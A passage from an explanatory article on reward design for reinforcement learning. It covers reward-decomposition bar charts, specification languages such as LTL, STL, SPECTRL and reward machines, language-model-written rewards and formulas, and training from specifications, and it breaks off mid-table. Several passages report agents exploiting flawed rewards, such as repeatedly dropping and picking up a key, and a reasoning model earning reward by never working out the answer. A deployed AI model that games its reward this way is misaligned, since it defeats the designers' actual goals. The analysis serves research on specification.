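Bars improved the answers in both games. The p-values were between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only when there were no bars. Combining it with bars gave no significant overall benefit, though it may have helped when priorities were close. One driving agent got 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants ranked these two correctly at the following rates:

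| | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Without bars | 18% | 26% |
| With bars | 44% | 55% |

Guessing among the three possible answers, which included "indifferent", would be right about 33% of the time. For a similarly close comparison in Ms. Pac-Man, accuracy was no higher than 31% in any condition.

The task suited the bars very well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because the bars showed almost exactly what participants were asked about. The overlap was even greater in Ms. Pac-Man, where the researchers decided which priorities were correct partly by looking at the agents' Q-values, the same numbers the bars showed. Participants who saw bars also saw still images, while the others saw videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bars.

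Septon and colleagues trained their agents to estimate the value of each reward part as if the future would go as well as possible for that part. The agents chose actions by adding up these estimates, so the bars showed how they chose, but not the rewards they would go on to get. Participants only had to identify the agents' priorities, so the study doesn't test whether bars like these would mislead someone trying to predict an outcome.

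Still, the Ms. Pac-Man agents show why Q-values can be easier to interpret than rewards. A normal pill was worth 1 and a ghost between 20 and 160, yet the agent trained on those rewards prioritised pills because the maze contains so many. The bars showed Q-values, which already add up rewards over time. Most people left out that step in Hungry Thirsty.

### Measuring what people have understood

The two studies measured different things, so it is hard to compare their results. In 2021, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* proposed four tests that researchers could use together:

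- describe in your own words how the robot decides
- pick the features that matter from a list and say how much each one counts
- choose the best of several trajectories
- draw the trajectory you think is best.

The first two test knowledge of the reward function, and the others test knowledge of the resulting behaviour. The paper predicts that showing people the features and weights will work better for simple tasks, and showing them behaviour will work better for complex ones. It counts reward decomposition as a way of showing behaviour.

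The score for the last test is the return of the person's trajectory divided by the best possible return. At γ = 0.9, someone who draws the dry route for the delivery robot scores 4.78/6.39 ≈ 0.75. Under the shaped version of this reward, the returns are 2.78 and 4.39, so the same answer scores 0.63. The two reward functions describe the same task, so researchers who compare explanations need to keep the form of the reward fixed.

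The later paper *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compared a broad range of explanations in scenarios of varying complexity. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) cites a study in which handmade abstractions balanced understanding and workload better than other techniques. Each abstraction combines several features into one, such as "comfort" for braking, steering and noise. Finding good abstractions automatically was still an open problem.

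### Where reward bars can mislead

Someone has to choose the parts, and the same reward can be divided in many ways. Suppose the designer of the car splits safety's advantage of 8 into 4 for pedestrians and 4 for vehicles. Progress also has an advantage of 4, so any two of the three outweigh the disadvantages of 5. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties lexicographically, so the explanation would name pedestrians and progress and leave out vehicles. The car behaves as before, but safety now seems to be only half of the reason.

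An explanation can also leave out part of the reward. Septon and colleagues' driving agents lost 3 points for a crash, but the charts had bars only for the three positive rewards, so readers could not see how much the crash penalty affected a choice.

Splitting reward into parts can also mislead when earning one part requires earning another. In Anderson and colleagues' game, the agent's first attack earned 21 points for damaging an enemy and 100 for destroying it. These look like two separate reasons, but the agent can't destroy an enemy without damaging it. A designer who removed the reward for damage to eliminate one of them might see no change in the agent's behaviour.

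Explanations also become harder to read as the number of parts grows. Van Seijen and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent learned nearly 1,800 value functions, far too many to read as bars in a chart. Minimal sufficient explanations shorten the list, but they omit some of the parts.

Another limitation is that a bar chart compares single actions, and the fault may lie in a whole pattern of behaviour. Under participant 25's reward for Hungry Thirsty, the best behaviour in the hardest layout is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the designer asks why the agent drinks instead of taking a step towards the food. The Q-value for the step assumes that the agent then returns to its usual policy, which is to turn round and drink. Drinking comes out ahead by about 0.29 for avoiding being both hungry and thirsty, and by about 0.09 for staying hungry but not thirsty. The difference for "neither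 hungry nor thirsty" is zero because neither choice leads to eating, so the chart doesn't show why the agent never eats.

To find out, the designer has to decompose the reward for the two whole behaviours. Over 100 steps, with the same simplifications as before, they earn:

| Reward type | Drinking forever | Cycling between water and food |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −39.3 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 30 | 11.4 |
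| Thirsty, not hungry | 0 | −0.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 20.4 |
| Total | 30 | −8.3 |

The problem is that the penalty for walking back to the water hungry and thirsty is almost twice as large as the reward for eating. The designer can get these numbers without training a second agent, by writing a simple program that follows the intended cycle and recording its rewards by type.

Finally, a bar shows what the agent predicts but not why. Its label comes from the reward function, but the network may be responding to something else. In CoinRun, for example, all the reward came from the coin, so a decomposition would have had a single bar labelled "coin". But the critic had learned to value the end of the level, so that bar would have been tall at the end wall even with no coin there.

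## Writing the task in a specification language

The delivery robot's designer wanted it to fetch the parcel, take it to the door and keep off the wet patch. The designer expressed this as two numbers, +10 for the door and −1 for the wet patch. Whether the robot stayed dry then depended on those numbers, the discount factor and the lengths of the routes. A *specification language* is a formal language for writing down the task itself. The designer states which trajectories count as success, and a program called a compiler works out the rewards for training.

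Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designing a reward function mixes stating what the agent should accomplish with choosing rewards that will guide it there. A specification is meant only to state what the agent should accomplish. Specification languages are declarative, which means they describe a result without the steps that produce it, as a database query does. Denil, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2017), in *Programmable Agents*, gave a robot arm goals such as "the hand is near the red cube", written as tiny programs. A checker with access to the objects' true positions tested whether the goal held, and the result, +1 or −1, was the reward.

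### Tasks that depend on the past

Some tasks can't be specified with a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues gives the example of going to a target and coming back. In the corridor between the start and the target, a step towards the start is progress on the way back but a mistake on the way out, yet the reward must be the same for both steps. The delivery robot avoids this problem only because its state includes whether it has the parcel.

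*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no reward function over single steps can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable (always left, always right, always up, always down), and no such reward function gives all four a higher return than every other policy.

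A smaller case, which they liken to the logical operation XOR, shows why. Suppose a robot passes two checkpoints on every round, whatever it does, and flashes a red or a green light at each. The task is to use a different colour at each checkpoint. Let $a_R$ and $a_G$ be what red and green contribute to the return at one checkpoint, and $b_R$ and $b_G$ what they contribute at the other. Then

$$(a_R + b_G) + (a_G + b_R) = (a_R + b_R) + (a_G + b_G)$$

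The left side is the sum of the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the sum for the two unacceptable ones. The sums are equal, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones.

The result depends on what the state contains. If the state also recorded the last colour, a reward of 1 for changing colour would be enough. So these examples show a need for memory more than for logic, and a specification language is one way to describe that memory.

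Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task, and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. That suggests the problem isn't confined to contrived examples, although random sets of policies don't much resemble the tasks people want done.

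Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments without any single reward function working in both, so a reward function that suits one environment may not carry over to another.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three more classes of task that single-step rewards can't always capture: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do, such as "always be able to get back to the charger". Linear temporal logic can't express that last example either, because each formula describes a single trajectory, not the alternatives to it.

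### The delivery task in linear temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) builds formulas from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. The delivery robot needs three: *parcel* (it is at the shelf where it picks up the parcel), *door* and *wet*. The usual connectives are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". LTL adds four operators about time:

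| Operator | Also written | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X a | ○a | *a* is true at the next step |
| F a | ◇a | *a* is true now or at some later step ("eventually") |
| G a | □a | *a* is true now and at every later step ("globally") |
| a U b | | *b* is true now or later, and *a* is true at every step until then |

The delivery task is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg wet \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}\,(parcel \wedge \mathbf{F}\, door)$$

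That is, the robot is never on the wet patch, and at some step it is at the shelf, and at that step or a later one it is at the door. Small changes to the formula alter the task:

- **F** *parcel* ∧ **F** *door* drops the order. The robot could visit the door, then fetch the parcel and keep it.
- **F**(*parcel* ∧ **X F** *door*) makes the door come at a strictly later step. This would matter if the shelf were next to the door.
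- Adding ¬*door* **U** *parcel* forbids going to the door empty-handed.

LTL formulas usually describe trajectories that never end, so **G** ¬*wet* requires the robot to stay off the patch even after the delivery. A designer who cares only about the trip could write ¬*wet* **U** (*parcel* ∧ (¬*wet* **U** *door*)).

With the original reward and γ = 0.9, the robot drove through the puddle because the penalty was below about 2.79. The formula has no such threshold. The wet route fails, however short it is. (Discounting can come back in when a compiler turns the formula into rewards.)

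### Adding distances and deadlines

In LTL, "eventually" could mean next week. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) replaces true-or-false propositions with comparisons of measured quantities, and attaches time intervals to the operators. Let $d_{parcel}$, $d_{door}$ and $d_{wet}$ be the robot's distances in metres from the shelf, the door and the patch, with time in seconds:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,120]}(d_{wet} > 0.2) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\big(d_{parcel} < 0.5 \,\wedge\, \mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}(d_{door} < 0.5)\big)$$

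The robot must stay more than 20 cm from the patch for two minutes. It must come within half a metre of the shelf in the first minute, and then within half a metre of the door no more than a minute later. The inner interval starts when the robot reaches the shelf, so a robot that gets there after 40 seconds has until 100 seconds, not 120, to reach the door.

Because the formula compares numbers, it can also grade a trajectory. The margin for $d_{door} < 0.5$ is 0.5 minus the distance. "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" the larger, while **G** takes the smallest margin over its interval and **F** the largest. A positive result means success and a negative one means failure. Here are two trajectories that keep to the deadlines:

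| | Shelf | Door | Patch | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 0.3 m from the patch, stops 0.2 m from the door | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Passes 0.6 m from the patch, stops 0.7 m from the door | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Only the worst margin counts, so stopping closer to the door wouldn't improve the top row's grade. The grade also depends on the choice of units, which effectively acts as a weight. If the designer adds a speed limit, the formula compares metres with metres per second, and changing the limit to kilometres per hour would multiply its margin by 3.6.

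### Achieve, ensuring, sequence and choice

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, designed a smaller language, SPECTRL, for people who have a sequence of steps in mind. It has four constructs, where *b* is a condition on a single state and φ is a task:

- **achieve** *b*: some state on the trajectory satisfies *b*.
- φ **ensuring** *b*: the trajectory accomplishes φ, and every state on it satisfies *b*.
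- φ₁ **;** φ₂: the trajectory splits into two parts, with φ₁ accomplished in the earlier part and φ₂ in the later one.
- φ₁ **or** φ₂: the trajectory accomplishes at least one of the two.

The delivery task becomes

> (achieve at_parcel ; achieve at_door) ensuring dry

and if the building also has a back door that would do just as well,

> (achieve at_parcel ; (achieve at_door or achieve at_back_door)) ensuring dry

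The brackets determine which goals *ensuring dry* applies to. If it is attached only to *achieve at_door*, the robot may splash through the patch on its way to the shelf.

A SPECTRL task is over once the agent has accomplished it. Under the definition in the 2025 tutorial, an infinite trajectory succeeds if some initial part of it succeeds, so the robot may drive through the puddle afterwards. The LTL formula with **G** ¬*wet* forbids that. SPECTRL also can't express a task like "keep patrolling the corridor", which in LTL is **G F** *corridor*, meaning that at every step there is another visit still to come.

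The user writes the conditions in a specification as functions of the state. In one example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, *reach x* is true when the robot is less than 1 unit from *x*. The user also supplies a number for each condition, such as 1 minus the distance, so that the compiler can give partial credit. The language combines these numbers using the same minimum and maximum rules as STL.

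### The delivery task as a reward machine

A *reward machine* makes explicit the memory that a formula leaves implicit. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite-state machine that changes state as events happen and outputs rewards. In the simple version, the reward for each transition is a number. One of the paper's examples is close to the delivery task, with an agent that fetches coffee for an office without stepping on any of the decorations.

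The delivery machine starts in the state *empty*. It has one other working state, *carrying*, and two final states, *delivered* and *failed*:

| State | Events at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | wet | failed | 0 |
| empty | parcel, not wet | carrying | 0 |
| empty | neither | empty | 0 |
| carrying | wet | failed | 0 |
| carrying | door, not wet | delivered | 1 |
| carrying | neither | carrying | 0 |

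At each step a *labelling function* looks at what just happened in the building and outputs the set of events that are true. The machine works only from that set. Here are a successful trajectory and a failed one:

| Step | Success: events | State | Reward | Failure: events | State | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | empty | 0 | door | empty | 0 |
| 2 | parcel | carrying | 0 | parcel | carrying | 0 |
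| 3 | none | carrying | 0 | none | carrying | 0 |
| 4 | door | delivered | 1 | wet | failed | 0 |

The failed robot gets no reward when it visits the door at step 1, because the machine is still in *empty*. The successful robot gets a reward of 1 at the same door because the machine is in *carrying*. The reward therefore depends on history if the agent's state includes only its location in the building, but depends only on the current step if it also includes the machine's state. The agent also needs to know the machine's state to choose which way to go.

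Some trajectories end in neither final state, for example because time runs out while the robot is still in the corridor. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) call these trajectories incomplete. They use the three categories of goal, dead-end and incomplete trajectories to check whether a machine encodes a task correctly.

Reward machines can do things that the other three notations can't. If the transition on *door* goes back to *empty* and still gives a reward of 1, the robot earns a point for every parcel it delivers. If a step on the wet patch gives a reward of −1 and leaves the state unchanged, the original trade-off between speed and splashing returns. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that, in the general version where each state outputs a whole reward function, any single-step reward function is a reward machine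 with one state. However, the designer is choosing numbers again, and can get them wrong in the same ways as before.

The machine's memory is also finite. It can have separate states for one, two and three visits to the shelf, but it can't base rewards on a count with no upper limit.

### Describing part of the world, and reward programs

The languages so far describe only the task. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023), in *RLang*, wanted people to be able to tell an agent anything useful they know, including how the world works and what a sensible policy looks like. Some of what the delivery robot's designer knows would look like this in their language:

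```
Factor position := S[0:2]
Factor parcels := S[2]
Constant door_cells := [[5, 2]]
Constant wet_cells := [[3, 1]]
Proposition loaded := parcels >= 1
Goal delivered := loaded and position in door_cells

Effect splash:
    if A == right and (position + [1, 0]) in wet_cells:
        Reward -1

Policy main:
    if loaded:
        Execute go_to_door
    else:
        Execute go_to_shelf
```

`S` is the current state, a list of numbers, and `A` is the current action. A `Factor` names part of the state, a `Proposition` is true or false in each state, and a `Goal` marks the states to reach. An `Effect` describes what follows from an action. Here it specifies a reward, but it could also predict the robot's next position. The `Policy` is advice and needn't be complete or optimal. An `ActionRestriction` could rule out the step onto the patch, and an `Option` would define a longer action with conditions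 for starting and stopping.

When the learning algorithm queries something an RLang program doesn't cover, the program returns "unknown" and the agent learns that part by trial and error. But every RLang statement is about a state, an action and a next state, so RLang has no operator for "first this, then that". The goal above works only because the state includes the number of parcels on board.

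In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2021) keep the reward function but write it as a short, readable program. In their example, an agent in a gridworld has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The engineer writes the program's structure, with a branch for each event, and leaves the reward amounts as holes to be filled in. The program takes the whole trajectory so far as input, so a reward can depend on what happened earlier.

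The values that fill the holes need to be chosen carefully. If the reward is 1 for picking up the key and only −0.5 for dropping it, the agent gains 0.5 every time it drops the key and picks it up again, and it may never get to the door. This is the same problem as the circling bicycle. The engineer can prevent it by requiring the two rewards to add up to zero or less, and can also require that no other event has a larger reward than reaching the goal. An algorithm then looks for values that meet the constraints and fit an expert's demonstrations. Zhou and Li's division of labour seems sensible, since people are better at listing the events that matter than at choosing reward values for them.

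### What the languages leave out

A logical specification classifies each trajectory as a success or a failure, with nothing in between. SPECTRL's stated objective is to maximise the probability of success. Suppose the robot's wheels slip, and it delivers the parcel without getting wet 98% of the time by an 8-step route and 98.1% of the time by an 80-step route. Under this objective, the 80-step route is better, even if the parcel is needed urgently. Or suppose a burst pipe floods every corridor. Every policy then has a success probability of zero, so delivering the parcel with wet wheels is no better under the specification than standing still.

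STL's grades don't fill this gap because they measure how far a trajectory is from the boundary between success and failure, not how much a failure matters to people.

| Language | Can express | Leaves out | The author supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | order, bans, endless repetition | clock time, degrees of preference, trade-offs | propositions |
| STL | the same, with distances and deadlines | trade-offs between requirements | measurements and thresholds |
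| SPECTRL | sequences, choices and bans, for tasks that end | endless tasks, trade-offs | conditions on states, with a grade for each |
| Reward machine | whatever a finite memory can track, including trade-offs | unlimited counting | events, states, transitions and rewards |
| RLang | goals, rewards, advice, facts about the world | order, unless the state records it | names for parts of the state |
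| Reward program | rewards that depend on history, including trade-offs | nothing in principle, but the amounts may be unknown | events, and either amounts or demonstrations |

### Someone has to define "wet"

Every entry in the last column depends on something outside the language to decide, at each moment, whether the robot is at the door or on the wet patch. In a gridworld, this is a lookup table. For a robot with a camera, it is a perception system that makes mistakes, and these lead to errors in evaluating the formula even when the formula itself is flawless.

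Detector errors add up over a trip. Suppose a detector wrongly reports *wet* on 1% of dry steps, independently each time. A dry trip of 100 steps would end in *failed* with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. A false *parcel* report is worse in a way, because it moves the machine to *carrying*, and the robot can then get its reward for arriving without a parcel.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) regard the labelling function as the main obstacle to wider use of reward machines, because engineers must build one by hand for each environment, often from internal data that a real robot wouldn't have. They use a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, to judge which propositions are true in each camera image. Since these labels can be wrong, their system keeps a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one.

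For example, suppose the robot is at the shelf on 2% of steps, and the detector reports *parcel* on 90% of those steps and 5% of the others. After one report, the probability that the machine should be in *carrying* is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27$$

so the system shouldn't yet treat the parcel as collected. Knowledge of the world helps as well. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a report of an open drawer can't carry the machine past the unlocking stage. The method still needs some human labelling, because Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimate the detector's error rates by comparing its output with correct labels.

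*ARM-FM* (2025) has AI models write both the reward machine and the code for its labelling function. The code is readable, but, as Parac, Ardon and colleagues note, the models work from the environment's source code, which a physical environment such as an office building doesn't have.

### Reward code written by language models

If formulas and machines are hard to write, a language model could write them from plain English. It could also skip the specification and write the reward function directly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the direct approach on small gridworld tasks, such as finding a key to unlock a door. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the reward functions.

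The results varied widely. In a task where agents had to get past lava, they succeeded 64% of the time with no extra reward, but only 38% of the time with a reward function that the model wrote in one attempt. Two faults kept recurring. One was what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, where small bonuses add up until they outweigh the reward for the task. A likely sign is that the agent collects plenty of reward but rarely finishes the task. The other was that the model misread the interface, for example by mistaking what an action or a data field means.

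Results improved a lot when the model could revise its code after seeing training statistics and a list of common faults. On a corridor task, success rose from 31% to 87%. Much of that gain may come from the list of faults. In a later comparison, the one-attempt version got the same warnings and a full description of the interface, and revision then made no statistically significant difference in any of six tests.

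Reward functions from automatic search can fail just as badly. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on 50 that were meant to improve a language model's reasoning. Three of them left it far worse than the basic rewards did. One gave +1 if the correct answer didn't appear in the model's reasoning and −1 if it did, presumably to stop the model from revealing the answer early. A model can earn that reward by never working out the answer, and accuracy fell to 5.5%. Another gave a bonus of 5 for correct answers reached in 30 words or fewer, and the trained model got 1,270 of 1,319 questions wrong. The paper attributes the failures to rewards that don't depend on correctness, but this bonus did depend on it, so the pressure to be brief seems a better explanation.

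### Formulas written by language models

Translation into LTL is easier to score, because a program can check whether two formulas mean the same thing. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 897 random formulas, turned them into English by fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the results. The models under test then had to recover formulas with the same meaning. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, instead took 15 requirements from real software documents, collected 450 formulas from six models and judged them by hand. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), models had to use proposition names from a given context. These are the best scores for general-purpose language models:

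| Test | Best model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real requirements (Newcomb and Ochoa) | GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| Random formulas (Bayat and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% |
| Instructions for a robot among coloured regions (Bayat and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Requirements with given proposition names (*NeuroNL2LTL*) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% |

The bottom row is low partly because the models were older, but the test was also harder. Newcomb and Ochoa let each model invent its own propositions, whereas *NeuroNL2LTL* expected models to use names from the context, and they often wrote valid formulas with other names. Giving GPT-4o five worked examples raised its share of valid formulas from 67% to 78%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 8% to 15%. The harder test is more realistic because a robot's labelling function has a fixed list of events.

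Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy also fell as formulas grew larger and had more temporal operators nested inside one another, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. Some of the models' apparent errors were caused by faulty English paraphrases. The researchers checked the paraphrases that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases in the benchmark, which raised average scores by 9 to 11 percentage points.

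An older benchmark, *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), contains only 43 distinct patterns. According to Bayat and colleagues, it reports accuracies of around 95–100% when the propositions are abstract placeholders, but the five models they tested scored between 62% and 76% on requirements from the same benchmark.

Most of the errors aren't slips of notation. About a quarter of the 450 formulas that Newcomb and Ochoa collected were wrong, some in several ways:

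| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Leaves out part of the requirement | 32 |
| Badly formed proposition | 29 |
| Can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| Missing temporal operator | 18 |
| Defines propositions it never uses | 12 |
| Proposition written in the negative | 8 |
| Adds an implication that wasn't there | 7 |
| Misuses an operator | 6 |
| Wrong syntax | 2 |

*LTLGuard* (2026) improves small models by restricting their output to grammatical formulas and showing them similar solved examples. Judging by these counts, the grammar restriction would do little for large models, which rarely make grammatical errors.

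The requirement that caused the most trouble was that manual override is allowed except under two named conditions. Only 17% of first attempts were right. Models typically wrote that if neither condition holds, override is allowed at the next step. The same mistake is easy to make with the delivery robot. "The robot may use the lift except during a fire alarm" becomes

$$\mathbf{G}(\neg alarm \rightarrow lift\_allowed)$$

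An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false. Here the "if" part is false during an alarm, so the formula holds even if the robot is free to use the lift throughout a fire. Banning the lift during an alarm requires a separate clause, **G**(*alarm* → ¬*lift_allowed*).

Bayat and colleagues guard against such errors by translating the formula back into English with fixed rules and asking the user to confirm it before doing anything else. The lift formula would become something like "always, if there is no alarm, the lift is allowed". That sounds right, so the user would have to notice what is missing to catch the error.

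## Training an agent from a specification

Suppose the designer has chosen the formula ¬*wet* **U** (*parcel* ∧ (¬*wet* **U** *door*)), which tells the robot to stay off the wet patch until it has the parcel, and then to stay off the patch until it reaches the door. Training algorithms need a reward at every step, which the formula doesn't supply, so a compiler has to derive one from the formula.

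### From a formula to a reward

One way to start is to rewrite the formula after each step so that it covers only what remains to be done, a technique known as progression:

| What remains | After *parcel* | After *door* | After *wet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬*wet* **U** (*parcel* ∧ (¬*wet* **U** *door*)) | ¬*wet* **U** *door* | unchanged | false |
| ¬*wet* **U** *door* | unchanged | true | false |

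A step with none of these events changes nothing. However long the robot wanders, only four remainders can come up: the two formulas in the table, "true" and "false". They match the reward machine's four states, *empty*, *carrying*, *delivered* and *failed*, so the compiler can build the machine by listing the remainders and the events that lead from one to another. (Formulas about endless behaviour need a more elaborate automaton, which accepts a trajectory if it keeps returning to certain states.)

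The compiler then adds the machine's state, or stage, to the agent's own state. In a building with 100 positions, the robot has 200 situations to learn about before delivery, because each position occurs once in *empty* and once in *carrying*. The reward is 1 for the transition into *delivered* and 0 for every other transition.

A single reward at the end makes learning slow, but the compiler can use the machine to work out how much of the task is left and add shaping without further input from the designer. Parac and colleagues give each stage a potential equal to the number of machine states minus the number of transitions still needed. This gives 2 for *empty* and 3 for *carrying*. With γ = 0.9, picking up the parcel adds 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, while a step without progress adds −0.2 in *empty* and −0.3 in *carrying*. In their coffee-delivery task, agents learned faster with this shaping and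 ended up with slightly higher returns.

Their formula also assigns a potential of 4 to the successful final state and a very large negative potential to the failed one. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the task only if final states have a potential of zero. Unless the code resets both potentials to zero, the shaping adds a bonus for delivering and a heavy penalty for failing.

After that, any standard algorithm can train the agent.

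### Learning about every stage from one step

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced a version of Q-learning, called QRM, that makes better use of the machine. It keeps a separate set of Q-values for each stage. After every step, it looks up what the machine would have done in each of its stages and updates all the sets at once. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, write the update for stage *v* as

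$$Q^{v}(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{v'}(s',a')$$

where *r* is the reward the machine would give in stage *v*, *v′* is the stage it would move to, and the arrow means that the old value moves part of the way towards the new one.

Suppose the robot steps up to the door before it has found the parcel. The step earns no reward in the robot's actual stage, *empty*, but it would have completed the delivery in *carrying*, so its Q-value in *carrying* moves towards 1. The next time the robot passes the cell before the door, the *carrying* value of stepping forward moves towards 0.9, and so on back along the corridor. The robot can therefore learn the way to the door before it has picked anything up.

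This works only if the stage has no effect on how the robot moves. If a heavy parcel made the wheels slip more, a step without the parcel would be poor evidence about the same step with it.

Experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) show the benefit of the extra memory. A robot in a 15 × 11 office had to visit one room, then another, then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. QRM reached the best possible score, while ordinary Q-learning, which received only the robot's position, scored poorly. A deep network that received the last 100 states also scored poorly in a version with continuous positions. Krug and Neider thought that 100 states should have been enough to cover the task, but the network had to learn which of them mattered. Deep versions of QRM did well on this continuous task, though not optimally.

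### Turning degrees of satisfaction into rewards

Signal temporal logic can also supply the reward, because it grades a trajectory by its smallest margin. If the agent receives that grade at the end of each trip, stopping 3 metres from the door earns −2.5 and stopping 0.7 metres away earns −0.2, so stopping closer earns a higher reward even before the agent first succeeds.

Maximising the average grade doesn't always maximise the chance of success. A cautious policy that always succeeds with a margin of 0.1 averages 0.1. A policy that succeeds on 80% of trips with a margin of 0.4, and misses by 0.2 on the rest, averages 0.28, so it scores higher despite failing more often.

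Jothimurugan and colleagues' compiler for SPECTRL, the language with *achieve* and *ensuring*, combines grades with memory. It turns each task into a *task monitor*, which resembles a reward machine that also stores a few numbers. For the delivery task, it would record the margin at the shelf, the margin at the door and the closest approach to the wet patch. The reward for a completed task is the smallest of these numbers. The robot may pass the shelf several times at different distances, so the agent also chooses when to count the pickup as done and move on to the next stage.

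An unfinished trajectory gets partial credit:

$$\text{reward} = \max \alpha + 2C\,(d - D) + C_\ell$$

Here α is the margin for moving on to the next stage, and the maximum runs over the steps since the robot entered its last stage. *C* is an upper bound on the size of α, *d* is the number of stages completed, *D* is the number in the whole task, and $C_\ell$ is a lower bound on the reward for finishing. With *C* = 10, *D* = 2 and $C_\ell$ = 0, and leaving the wet patch aside:

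| Outcome | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| gets within 3 m of the shelf | (0.5 − 3) − 40 | −42.5 |
| has the parcel, gets within 4 m of the door | (0.5 − 4) − 20 | −23.5 |
| delivers with a margin of 0.1 | | 0.1 |

The large steps between stages ensure that a trajectory that gets further never receives less credit. Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that this credit preserves the ranking of completed trajectories, and therefore the best policy when nothing happens by chance. For tasks with chance events, they had only experimental evidence, and a policy with a higher average can be less likely to succeed. Using the values in the table, a policy that delivers on half of its trips and otherwise gets no further than the top row averages −21.2, while one that delivers on only 40% but otherwise always gets the parcel averages −14.1.

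The method worked well on small tasks. The original tests used a point-like robot on a plane with an obstacle and, in one case, a fuel limit. The seven tasks ranged from reaching one target to visiting five in order. SPECTRL came close to 100% success in every run on five of the tasks, and in four of five runs on the two longest. The published learning curves leave out the best and worst of the five runs, so they don't show the failed runs. An earlier method that used the grade as the reward, but gave its network no memory, did poorly on tasks with three or more targets.

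### Planning over the stages

Agents can also finish one stage in a way that makes the next likely to fail. Suppose two shelves hold suitable parcels. The robot reaches the near shelf 95% of the time, but only 30% of its trips from there to the door stay dry. It reaches the far shelf 90% of the time, and 95% of its trips from there succeed. An agent that learns to reach a shelf before it learns to reach the door will tend to settle on the near shelf, even though the whole task then succeeds only 0.95 × 0.30 ≈ 29% of the time, compared with 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86% via the far shelf.

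DiRL, a compositional method from 2021, deals with this by representing the task as a graph. Each edge is one leg, such as "from the far shelf to the door, staying dry", and has its own policy. The algorithm trains a policy for a leg, estimates its chance of success, and looks for the path whose chances have the highest product, much as a route planner looks for the shortest route. The order of training matters because each policy must be trained from the positions where the robot will begin that leg. The algorithm therefore works outwards from the start, using the policies it has already trained to generate starting positions for the next leg.

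The method does not guarantee finding the best policy overall, since the best way to finish one leg may depend on the next. Jothimurugan and colleagues report in their 2025 tutorial that it still outperformed earlier approaches on tasks such as picking up and placing objects with a simulated robot arm, using fewer than 400,000 samples.

### Following formulas that training didn't include

These methods each train an agent for one task, so changing the formula means retraining. Newer methods train a single policy on many formulas, in the hope that it can follow ones it hasn't seen. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these newer methods on a benchmark with 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments.

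In one environment, a simulated robot moves among coloured zones. A typical familiar task, structured like the delivery, is to avoid green until reaching blue or magenta, then keep avoiding green until reaching yellow. The unfamiliar tasks took about twice as many steps, so as a rough benchmark, the last column gives the success rate to expect if an unfamiliar task were simply two familiar ones in a row.

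| Method | What the policy receives | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Familiar rate squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
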